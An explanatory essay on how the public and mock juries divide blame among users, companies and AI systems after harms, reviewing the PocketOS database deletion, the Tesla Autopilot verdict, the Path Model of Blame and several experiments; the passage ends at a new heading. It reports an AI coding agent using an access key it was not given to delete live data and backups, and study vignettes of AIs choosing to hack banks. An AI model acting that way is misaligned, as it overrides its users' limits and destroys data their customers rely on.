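# How the public assigns blame among users, companies and AI systems after harms

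## What does it mean to blame someone for a harm that involved an AI system?

When an AI system plays a part in a death, a financial loss or a wrongful decision, people may blame the user, the company that offered the system, the company that built it, the software itself or even the person harmed. Psychologists study how people divide that blame, mostly by asking participants to read about an incident and rate how much each party is to blame. Legal researchers study real and mock juries, and philosophers debate whether anyone in such cases deserves blame. The findings are hard to compare without knowing what each researcher counted as blame and how they collected the judgments.

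On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was working in a test copy of the software when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The block turned out to hold the live data, and deleting it also erased the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Rental firms lost bookings, and some could not find records for customers arriving to pick up their cars. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later restored the data.

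The victims here were the rental firms and their customers. The user, the person or business that instructs the system, was PocketOS. The deployer, the company that offers the system to users, was Cursor, which sells the coding agent. The developer, the company that builds the AI, was Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.6 ran inside Cursor's product. The AI system itself is the fifth party. The deployer and developer are often the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment with mock jurors, cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, as a case where the two were separate. They think such companies will mostly divide responsibility by contract.

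Real incidents can involve more parties than that. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway more than the agent because Railway kept the backups in the same place as the original data. Many people online blamed Crane. A French report by Baba Aissa (2026) quotes one verdict on him in its headline, *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault").

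PocketOS also lost its own data, so the user was partly a victim. In most laboratory stories, the victim is someone other than the user. For example, participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) read about a user whose AI system hacks into bank accounts, and participants in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024) imagined giving a friend a poisonous mushroom on the advice of an app.

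In many of the deaths that families have linked to chatbots, the user was also the victim. Carro and Lagnado begin their paper with two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died by suicide after disclosing suicidal thoughts to Character.AI and ChatGPT. Laboratory results are hard to apply to such cases. In the mushroom study, participants blamed the poisoned friend least, and blamed themselves, as the user, about as much as the AI and more than its developers. Those ratings don't show how people judge someone who is both user and victim. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, also suggested that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models of blame.

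### Blame, causal responsibility, fault and liability

Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault for a harm. Causal responsibility is how much a party's action contributed to the harm, whether or not the party did anything wrong. In law, fault is the share of blame that a judge or jury assigns to a party, and liability is the duty to pay.

The first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, shows how these four can differ. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee's distraction was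 a "but-for" cause, meaning the crash would not have happened without it. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

Tesla bore a third of the fault but owed the whole judgment of roughly $243 million. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's third came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier and was not a defendant, so the judgment did not make him pay his two-thirds. The two sides continued to dispute moral blame. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla said McGee alone was to blame, and that the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the company had refused to accept responsibility "from day one". The appeal was still open in July 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

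Legal rules can create a wider gap between fault and liability than this. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. Under contributory negligence, the victim's own 1% defeats the whole claim. Most American states use a milder rule, but a victim with most of the fault still usually gets nothing. It therefore matters in court, as it does in experiments, whether the user is also the victim. Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee himself had been hurt, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with no compensation in most states.

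People can blame an AI system, but it cannot be legally at fault under American tort law, which does not treat it as a person. People can also see an AI system as a cause of harm without blaming it to the same degree. When Carro and Lagnado described a user who ordered an AI system to hack bank accounts, participants rated the AI 62 out of 100 as a cause and 47 for blame. They rated the user 82 as a cause and 87 for blame.

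Blame is easy to confuse with anger and with the judgment that an act was wrong. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, observe that people can be angry at bad weather or physical pain with no culprit in mind. They can also call an act wrong without condemning the person who did it. Blame targets an agent, and the person who expresses it has to be able to give grounds. It is acceptable to say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". This leaves some doubt about what participants mean when they give software a high blame score. A few may only be reporting that it annoyed them.

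### The Path Model of Blame

Malle and colleagues also proposed the Path Model, which describes how people get from an event to a judgment of blame. Several researchers studying AI have since used it.

The process of blaming begins when an observer notices an event that breaks a norm. The observer then looks for an agent, a person or group, who caused it. An observer who finds no agent may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If there is an agent, the observer judges whether they caused the event intentionally, and the next step depends on that judgment.

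If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence or a greater good lowers the blame, and a selfish or vengeful motive raises it. If the event was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Obligation often follows from a role, such as a driver's duty to look out for pedestrians. Capacity covers both the ability to foresee the event and the practical means to stop it. According to the model, an agent who caused accidental harm attracts blame only if the observer believes or assumes that both conditions hold.

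The PocketOS deletion broke an obvious norm, since the agent destroyed customers' records without permission. The rest of the path looks different for each party:

| Party | Cause? | Intended the harm? | Obligation to prevent it? | Capacity to prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rental firms and their customers (victims) | No, so the path ends here | – | – | – |
| PocketOS (user) | Yes: it set the task and had a key to live data on its computer | No | Yes: its customers relied on it to look after their records | It could have kept the key elsewhere; whether it could have foreseen the deletion is disputed |
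| Cursor (deployer) | Yes: its product carried out the command | No | Yes, the more so if it advertised safeguards | Probably: it could have blocked destructive commands until a person approved them |
| Anthropic (developer) | Yes, at one remove: its model generated the command | No | Arguable | Limited: it could train the model to check first, but it did not control PocketOS's setup |
| The AI agent | Yes, most directly | It deleted storage deliberately, if that word applies, but guessed that only test data would go | Only if norms apply to software | It could have asked first; whether it could have known better is disputed |

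Crane and his critics mostly agree on the first two columns of answers but disagree about obligation and capacity. Crane admitted one error ("Our mistake was having a production key on our computer") but said he had bought the best model on sale, written explicit safety rules and trusted vendors who advertised safeguards. He compared himself to a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist. In the Path Model's terms, he was arguing that he could not have foreseen the failure and that the vendors had the duty to prevent it. He also cited earlier reports of Cursor ignoring users' rules, which strengthen the case that Cursor could have foreseen the failure but weaken his own defence a little if he could have read them beforehand.

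The agent's row is the hardest to fill in. Malle and colleagues require a blamable agent to be able to understand and remember norms and to adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people excuse infants. After the deletion, the agent produced what looked like a confession, including the line "I violated every principle I was given." Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and do not truly understand the consequences of their actions. An observer who accepts this will stop at the causal step, much as they would with a faulty brake. Someone who takes the confession at face value can go on to the later steps. If they also regard the deletion as intentional, they will consider the agent's stated reason, fixing a credential problem, which is not malicious but does little to justify the deletion.

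In 2014, the evidence for the model was uneven and came from judgments of human beings. Many studies had found that people blame intentional violations more heavily than accidents. Malle and colleagues called the direct evidence on obligation sparse, because most experiments used agents who plainly had a duty. One exception they cite found that people hold those higher up a hierarchy to stronger obligations and blame them more when things go wrong. If the same is true of harms involving AI, people should blame companies more than individual users. The model has held up reasonably well in its first uses with AI. Nguyen and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers about its factors predicted fairly well which party their mock jurors would find more at fault.

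Some psychologists doubt that the reasoning runs in one direction. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* argues that blame may be part of a back-and-forth process in which people keep imagining how things might have gone differently. On that view, a reader who already dislikes Crane might choose the misplaced key as the cause because of that dislike. Malle and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that the order of the steps can vary when people already know some of the answers, and that emotion and motive affect the result.

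### Why people might blame a machine

Researchers have offered two main explanations for why people would blame a machine. The older one is mind perception, the degree to which people see a thing as having a mind. Psychologists divide it into agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. If a system seems able to plan and control itself, it also seems able to foresee a harm and avoid causing it, so observers can more easily believe that it should have known better.

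The other explanation is perceived autonomy, the extent to which an actor seems to choose its own goals and means, free of others' control. Carro and Lagnado varied this across versions of a story. In one, the user tells the AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the user asks only for money and the system chooses hacking. In the most autonomous version, the system chooses both the goal and the method. PocketOS resembles the middle version, because the company set a routine task and the agent chose deletion. Crane appealed to this autonomy when he wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative".

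The two explanations can lead to different conclusions about blame. Someone may think a coding agent has no inner life and still see that nobody told it to delete anything. A companion chatbot may seem to its user to have strong feelings but do little except follow the user's lead. The explanations also concern different steps of the Path Model. Mind perception affects whether people consider the machine a candidate for blame at all, and autonomy affects whose act they consider the harm to be. When the system seems to be under someone's control, an observer is likely to treat it as a tool and attribute the harm to whoever gave the instructions.

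### How researchers measure blame

Most experiments measure blame in one of two ways. In the first, participants rate each party on a separate scale. Carro and Lagnado used a scale from 0 to 100, and Mara and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "no blame at all" to "the greatest possible amount of blame". In the second, which Nguyen and colleagues used, participants divide a total of 100% among the parties, so one party's share can rise only if another's falls.

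The same opinions can look different depending on the response format. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, judge the PocketOS deletion and, when required to divide up 100% of the blame, do so in proportion to their separate ratings. The numbers are invented.

| | User | Deployer | Developer | AI system | Victims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, separate scales | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 240 |
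| Ben, separate scales | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Ana or Ben, 100% allocation | 33 | 33 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| Ana or Ben, 100% allocation, developer left off the list | 40 | 40 | – | 20 | 0 | 100 |

Ana blames everyone twice as much as Ben does, but their allocations are identical. The last row shows a bigger problem for research on AI. Adding the developer to the list cuts the user's share from 40% to 33%, even though neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about the user. If people rated each party on a separate scale, a fall like that would mean they had become more lenient toward the user.

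Real participants don't fit the examples of Ana and Ben so neatly. Some behave as if they had a fixed total even when nobody gives them one. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* cites Teigen and Brun (2011), whose participants gave two actors responsibility ratings that tended to add up to 100%. In Carro and Lagnado's study, by contrast, the average blame ratings for the user who ordered the hacking and the AI system that carried it out added up to 134.

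Asking people to divide 100% of the blame also limits what a study can find about how blame of one party relates to blame of another. Mara and colleagues asked whether people blame an AI system to spare themselves, and found no correlation between blaming the AI and blaming oneself. They could find this only because they used separate scales. When the total is fixed, every point given to the AI has to come from someone else, so self-blame would tend to fall as blame of the AI rose, even if nobody was trying to spare themselves.

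Asking participants to divide blame among the parties has the advantage of resembling how juries apportion fault. Nguyen and colleagues chose this method for that reason, and they use "blame" and "fault" interchangeably, so a 20% share for the AI in their data is a mock juror's finding of legal fault. Carro and Lagnado's participants rate each party separately, so a blame rating of 20 out of 100 is a mild moral criticism, and the same participant can still give the user 90.

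## Do people blame the AI system itself, and why?

Many people put some blame on an AI system, though usually less than on the humans involved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that 36% of mock jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of the two cases they judged. In the first of two experiments by Mara and colleagues, participants who saw only a mushroom app's verdicts rated the app's blame for a friend's poisoning at 4.15 out of 7 and their own at 5.34. That gap disappeared in the second experiment.

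Most of the experiments on why people blame machines date from before 2025. Participants judged imaginary robots, or real systems much weaker than the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, so their ratings are a poor guide to how much people would blame such an agent today. The experiments are more useful for showing which details of a story lead people to blame a machine more. Besides perceived mind and autonomy, researchers have looked at whether the machine seems to intend the harm and whether it seems human.

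### Real failures and biased decisions

In an early study, *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) used seven incidents from the news, including an AI beauty-contest judge that picked mostly light-skinned winners. They varied whether the moral violation happened and whether participants learned about the AI's algorithm. When the violation did happen, only 43.5% of participants were sure they had read about something immoral. The violation made participants see more wrongness in the AI, but not in the organisation, the programmer or the users.

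Five years later, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha found almost the reverse in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). They ran three experiments with 1,153 Americans. In the first (209 participants), an AI system rejects a job applicant, Taylor. In the other two (406 and 538), a hospital's AI system decides that Taylor, now a patient, is not a critical case, and Taylor either gets medication or dies. Some participants read no explanation for the decision. Others read an ordinary one, such as Taylor's lack of experience, or a discriminatory one, such as Taylor being a woman. Everyone then rated the AI, its developer and its user (the employer or hospital) separately, from 0 to 6.

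Lima and colleagues found no sign that having AI systems explain themselves makes it easier to hold the humans behind them to account, although some scholars had hoped it would. An ordinary explanation changed nobody's share of the blame, while a discriminatory one changed mostly the developer's. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in blame each change to the story accounts for.

| Change to the story | Blame of the AI | Blame of the developer | Blame of the user |
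| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job applicant: type of explanation | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Patient, first experiment: type of explanation | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Patient, first experiment: death or medication | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Patient, second experiment: type of explanation | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Patient, second experiment: death or medication | 4% | 3% | 8% |

An AI system that turned a woman away because she was a woman got about as much blame as one that gave no reason. This is hard to reconcile with Shank and DeSanti's result. The difference may come partly from the comparisons. Shank and DeSanti compared a violation with no violation, while Taylor loses the job in every version of the first story and only the stated reason changes. Shank and DeSanti also measured wrongness, not blame. By 2023, more people may also have learned to trace an algorithm's bias to whoever built it, but neither team tested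 that.

Mara and colleagues found mixed evidence that explanations affect how much people blame the AI. In their first experiment (410 participants), the app highlighted the parts of the photo that mattered most to its verdict and showed similar mushrooms, which lowered blame of the AI from 4.15 to 3.72. They then tested three kinds of visual explanation separately on 501 people, and none had a reliable effect. Based on this evidence, I would not expect explanations to raise or lower blame of the AI much.

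### Intention and the capacity to feel

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) directly tested how an AI system's apparent intention affects blame. Their participants read about Lucy, who maintains machines at a car-parts plant in Michigan, and George, a factory robot that can learn and recognise faces. In the first experiment (276 participants), George kills Lucy by crushing her head. One group read that George did this intentionally, having learned that it could work faster without her interference. Another group read that George had malfunctioned and failed to recognise her, and a control group read neither explanation.

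Participants blamed the robot more when it acted intentionally than when it malfunctioned, by 0.65 standard deviations. They also blamed it more for intentional acts in a second experiment, where it only cut Lucy (186 participants), and in a third, where it cost the company about a fifth of its quarterly profit (151 participants). In all three experiments, people still blamed the developers more than the robot or the company.

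Besides ruling out intention, though, a malfunction suggests that the robot could not have done otherwise, which lowers blame in the Path Model. The control group blamed George more than the malfunction group did and less than the intention group did, so both details seem to matter. The experiment can't show how people come to see intention in a machine, because the story told them. Nobody could give PocketOS's customers that information about the coding agent.

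Sullivan and Fosso Wamba also asked about George's mind. People who read the intentional version of the killing credited the robot with more agency (5.53 out of 7, against 4.76 after a malfunction) and more experience (2.65 against 1.82). The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of intention's effect on blame ran through each of these perceptions. In the first two experiments, part of the effect ran through perceived experience, but not through perceived agency. The intentional version of the killing ended by noting that nobody knew whether George felt remorse, which might have led readers to attribute feelings to the robot. But the finger-cutting story had no such line and gave the same result.

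*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) came to the opposite conclusion. Its 145 participants each read eight of 24 short accident stories, such as one in which a metal rod on a production line impales a worker's shoulder. Four of the eight were about an "autonomous robot" and four about a "machine", but each accident was otherwise described the same way under either label. On seven-point scales, the robot label raised perceived agency by 0.27 and blame by 0.29. A second study, with 143 new participants, found increases of 0.30 and 0.35. It also measured perceived experience, meaning the capacity to feel, which people rated near zero for both robots and machines. Perceived agency helped explain the extra blame, but perceived experience did not.

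The two teams may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba measured agency with items such as recognising someone and communicating, but every participant had just read that George could recognise faces and take commands, so agency could explain little of the difference in blame. Their experience scale was broad, covering consciousness and personality as well as pleasure and anger. Dawtry and Callan asked about self-control and the power to influence events, which are closer to capacity in the Path Model.

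Neither team varied only the machine's capacity to feel. They varied the story and then measured what people thought of the machine's mind, so the link between mind and blame is a correlation even though it comes from an experiment. Blaming a robot may lead people to credit it with more of a mind. Dawtry and Callan thought this unlikely but did not test it in their first two experiments.

Their third experiment is better on this point. They described a military robot to 282 people as either more or less sophisticated, and had them rate its agency before they learned that it had shot a civilian girl. The more sophisticated robot scored higher on agency (4.24 against 3.15) and then got more blame (3.53 against 2.95). Its commanding officer's blame rating was about 5 in both versions. The description therefore did change how much people blamed the robot, but the more sophisticated version combined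 better sensors, better navigation and less human oversight. The extra blame could come from the robot seeming cleverer or from the reduced oversight.

### Autonomy and human-likeness

The robot-label experiments have a similar problem, since "autonomous robot" differs from "machine" both in autonomy and in the word "robot". Lima and colleagues tried to change autonomy alone by telling some participants that the hospital's AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed how much control participants thought the developer had, so the experiment could not show whether autonomy affects blame. People who believe that software does what its programmers tell it to do may be hard to persuade otherwise. Carro and Lagnado had more success with a stronger contrast, and their participants saw the AI as more of a cause when it chose its own means.

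The evidence that human-likeness affects blame is weaker. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and it communicated either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The car crashed in some stories and avoided a crash in others. Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the AI were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

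After a crash, an active assistant scored 47 points higher than an inactive one, while the driver scored 28 points lower. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant's rating rose by 137 points and the driver's fell by 43. Using a voice instead of a vibrating wheel made no difference, although speech is a fairly human trait. Participants consistently described the assistant as a tool, even though they gave it some responsibility.

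On average, people leaned towards disagreeing that the AI assistant was responsible for a crash, but gave it a good deal of credit when things went well. When there was no crash, an inactive assistant scored 165 points below the driver, whose rating could be at most 100, so its own rating was at most −65. An active assistant scored 137 points higher than the inactive one, or at most 72. After a crash, the active assistant's rating was 86 points lower, or at most −14. Longin and colleagues compare this difference to a bias in how people judge human advisers, who also seem more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones.

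Giving an AI system personal details may increase blame more than giving it a voice. Minjoo Joo gave some AI systems a name, an age, a height and a hobby, and people who saw a more human-like mind in an AI tended to blame it more, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*.

### Do people blame the AI only because the questionnaire lists it?

In these experiments, the researcher usually lists the AI as a possible target of blame, so participants rarely have to think of it themselves. A few people would probably also assign some blame to an ordinary object, such as a kettle, if it were listed.

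Longin and colleagues ran something close to the kettle experiment. They gave 194 new participants the same crash stories, but with an ordinary warning device instead of the AI. The questions still listed the device, but its responsibility rating did not rise when it was active. If being listed were enough to draw blame, the ordinary device's rating should have risen as the AI's did. This compares two separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but it is good evidence that something about AI matters. The robot-label experiments support the same conclusion with a fairer comparison, because the same people rated both kinds of machine on the same questions.

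The list could still raise everyone's ratings. If it added half a point to both the robot and the machine, the difference between them would stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors whether each party had any fault before asking for percentages, which gave the jurors an easy way to say no. Most never assigned the AI any fault, so people can resist the suggestion that it is to blame, but the suggestion may still have influenced the 36% who did assign it some.

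What people write in their own words is more informative. Lima and colleagues asked participants to explain their blame ratings for the AI and sorted 993 usable answers into categories that could overlap:

- 417 pointed to the machine's own role, for example "the AI made the judgment".
- 174 rejected the idea of blaming software at all.
- 443 mentioned the developer or the AI's programming.
- 194 mentioned how people used or supervised it.

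People who said the system was to blame rated its blame about 1.8 points higher on the seven-point scale, other things being equal, and those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine rated it about 1.4 points lower. These attitudes predicted blame of the AI far better than anything the researchers had varied in the stories. Lima and colleagues conclude that blame depends most on whether a person thinks a machine is a suitable thing to blame. I'd put it less strongly, because people gave these reasons just after making their ratings, and "the system is to blame" barely explains a rating.

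In their answers, some participants can give grounds for blaming the machine, which Malle and colleagues consider necessary for blame, while others think the question itself is mistaken. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, also read people's explanations and found that they more often denied AI systems agency and described them as programmed. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise for errors, participants distinguished between "the code", "the programmer" and "the company stakeholder". Some people evidently see the software as a separate candidate for blame. A better test would be to ask people who is to blame before naming any candidates.

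### Chatbots and agents since 2025

Newer research covers AI systems that people use. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. They scored moral agency from 0 to 100 by asking how wrong it would be for each one to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. An adult human scored 94, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored 55, close to a chimpanzee, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 23. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat.

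Across the AI systems, perceived agency and perceived experience correlated about equally strongly with moral agency, but some systems fit these correlations badly. Participants thought ChatGPT no more able to feel than a rock, but still gave it some moral responsibility. Cicero, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest rating for planning and self-control but a fairly low one for moral agency. The companion chatbot Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa scored above ChatGPT on moral agency, although people saw all three as about equally capable of planning. One possible reason is that a car or a mental-health chatbot can seriously harm a person, while a board-game player mostly can't.

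*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) puts more weight on what the machine does. In its first two studies, people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. That doesn't fit well with the idea that a machine has to seem human before people will blame it.

The mock-jury experiment is the closest thing to a test of mind perception with generative AI, and it found little sign that mind perception is related to blame. The fault jurors gave the AI had a correlation of 0.12 with the agency they saw in AI systems and 0.11 with the experience they saw in them. Either correlation could be zero, and the data rule out one above 0.3. These results call for caution because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems jurors use in daily life, not the ones in the stories. Also, 66% of jurors answered zero to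 both experience questions, which leaves little variation to correlate with fault.

The case itself made a larger difference. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 37% of judgments about an AI system that deleted a business's data, but in 16% of judgments about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The cases differ in several ways, including whether the deployer helped cause the harm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of autonomy. Some jurors' explanations are consistent with such an effect, though. One who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data wrote that it had acted "without checking with anyone first".

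## How do people divide blame between the user and the AI?

Some researchers have found that people blame an AI system more than its user, and others have found the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from the stories their participants read, especially whether the AI itself chose the harmful act. Some researchers also compared a user with an AI in the same story, while others compared an AI with a human who did the same thing, or compared people who worked with an AI to people who worked with a colleague. People can blame an AI more than its user and still blame it less than they would blame a human in its place.

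### An AI that hacks a bank

In all five experiments by Carro and Lagnado, British and American participants read about a hack of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. The hack cost the bank and its customers millions of dollars, and an AI system and a man called Henry Brown both played a part in it.

In the first experiment (50 participants), a user named Henry tells a widely used AI assistant only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and Henry's at 45.

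The second experiment included the version in which Henry orders the hack, which reversed the ratings to 47 for the AI and 87 for Henry. Henry's rating rose partly for reasons unrelated to AI, since he now asks for a crime and participants read that he was "a malicious user". The AI's lower rating is more informative because it carries out the same hack either way. Participants in this experiment gave it 74 when the hack was its own idea and 47 when it was Henry's.

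Giving the AI even more freedom barely changed how much people blamed it. In the most autonomous version, Henry only tells the AI about his political ideas and his hope of funding a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to hack the bank. The AI's blame rating was 73, almost the same as when Henry had asked it for money. People seem to have cared about who chose the crime, but not much about who set the goal of getting money.

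### A human in the AI's place

The third experiment (160 participants) swapped the roles, so an AI gave Henry the instructions and he did the hacking. Comparing it with the second experiment shows how much people blame a human and an AI for playing the same part.

| Part in the hack | Blame when a human plays it | Blame when an AI plays it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the order | 87 | 47 |
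| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked only for money and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

The human got at least 20 points more blame than the AI in every part. The gap was widest for carrying out an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because people think a human could have refused. A human who obeys seems to share the intention behind the order, whereas an AI seems to be under someone's control.

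The swapped stories are stranger than the originals, which makes the comparison less reliable. Participants read that the AI wanted the money to launch its own political campaign, and some may not have taken that seriously. The two experiments also used different participants, and those in the third experiment were about seven years older on average. But these differences probably can't fully explain gaps as large as 20 to 40 points.

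The last row of the table helps explain the AI's high ratings in the first experiment. People blamed the AI more than Henry when the AI chose the crime, but they blamed a human even more for making the same choice.

### Adding a developer and splitting the AI in two

Carro and Lagnado then added a negligent developer to the story. In the version where Henry asks only for money, the developer has skipped security tests that could have revealed the problem. Henry also leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping, although the developer expects users to watch it. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36.

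The blame rating for Henry, the human user, was 13 points lower than in the second experiment, and the AI's was 5 points lower. Only Henry's drop was statistically significant, and Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence reduces blame for the user but not for the AI. Their own analysis supports this only weakly, because they found no significant effect when they tested whether the developer changed the gap in blame between Henry and the AI.

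The developer's apparent effect also depends on which experiment the developer story is compared with. In the second experiment, Henry wanted money for a political campaign, a detail missing from both the first experiment and the developer story. Compared with the first experiment, the developer story produced 9 points less blame for Henry and 10 points less for the AI. These figures are rough because the first experiment had only 50 participants, but they suggest that adding the developer may have reduced the blame on both.

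In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer had discovered that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer's blame at 78, but they still rated Henry's at 88, about the same as without a developer in the story. Having another culprit seems to reduce the blame on a user whose own request was innocent, but to make little difference for one who asked for the crime.

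In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which plans the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carries it out. When Henry asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and Henry's at 28. The two parts of the AI averaged about 75, so describing them separately did not lower the AI's blame. Henry's blame was more than 20 points lower than in the second experiment. When he ordered the hack, participants rated his blame at 93.

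Participants lowered Henry's rating when the AI was presented as two things, even though they weren't asked to divide up 100%. Carro and Lagnado think people spread responsibility over all the contributors they read about. The longer description of the AI's work may instead have made Henry's vague request seem like a smaller contribution. Either way, a researcher can change how much people blame a user by describing the software in more detail.

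### A human and an AI on the same team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the bank hack result. In four experiments, a total of 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. Some read that a human employee worked with an AI system, and others that the employee worked with a human colleague. An internal investigation then finds that the team did something wrong, but does not establish which member was at fault.

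Participants divided responsibility with a slider that had one team member at each end. A score of 50 means an equal split, and a higher score means more responsibility for the employee. In some experiments participants imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

| What the team did | Who the employee was | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
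| Discriminated between applicants (first experiment) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified clients' financial information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Put the wrong file numbers on applications | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Lent more than clients could repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminated between applicants (fourth experiment) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discriminated between applicants (fourth experiment) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

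The employee's score was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one. (The paper's summary table gives the largest gap as 14 points, but the averages and regression in its results fit 13.) People responded in much the same way whether the wrong was minor (misnumbered files) or serious (falsified finances).

People can take more responsibility with an AI teammate than they would with a human one without taking more than the AI. In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate assigned themselves an average of 47.8, slightly less than half. In the other three experiments, the human's average was above 50.

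Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing a workplace AI as limited by its instructions and guardrails, and so assuming the human was free to question or override it. In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to rate which team member was more autonomous. The employee scored about 70 when paired with an AI and about 53 when paired with a human colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point effect on responsibility, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained.

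Even that share may be too high. Participants answered the autonomy questions after the responsibility questions and on the same kind of slider, so someone who had just assigned responsibility to the employee might have moved the next sliders the same way to be consistent. Nyilasy and colleagues ruled out two other explanations fairly well. Working with an AI did not make participants feel that their own worth was threatened. They saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

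The researchers did not preregister the experiments (publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data), so readers can't check whether they tried several analyses and reported the most favourable one. This is less of a worry because the same pattern appeared in four samples, though one team tested all four with very similar stories.

### Why the two sets of results can both be right

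Both teams attribute their findings to how autonomous the AI seemed to participants. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided autonomously to hack the bank, while Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did not know which team member had caused the problem and had to rely on their existing beliefs about AI in the workplace.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If Carro and Lagnado's participants had divided blame on a single slider, in proportion to their average ratings in the second experiment, Henry would have received about 65% when he ordered the hack and 40% when he asked only for money. In the loan experiments, people judging someone else gave the human employee 64% to 65% of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. They had no information about who did what, and they divided responsibility roughly as if the AI had been following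 the employee's orders.

The match could be a coincidence, because the stories and questions differ in many ways. A bank employee also has a professional duty to check loans, while Henry had no such role. Nyilasy and colleagues expect their effect to reverse when an AI has broad authority to make decisions, but they have not tested this. A good test would use the loan story and tell some participants, in one added sentence, that the AI changed the figures without being asked.

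The slider may also push responsibility toward the human, because people who think software can't be responsible have to move the slider toward the employee to express that view. That can't be the whole explanation, since participants in the driving studies rated each party on a separate scale and still often blamed the human more.

### Drivers and automated cars

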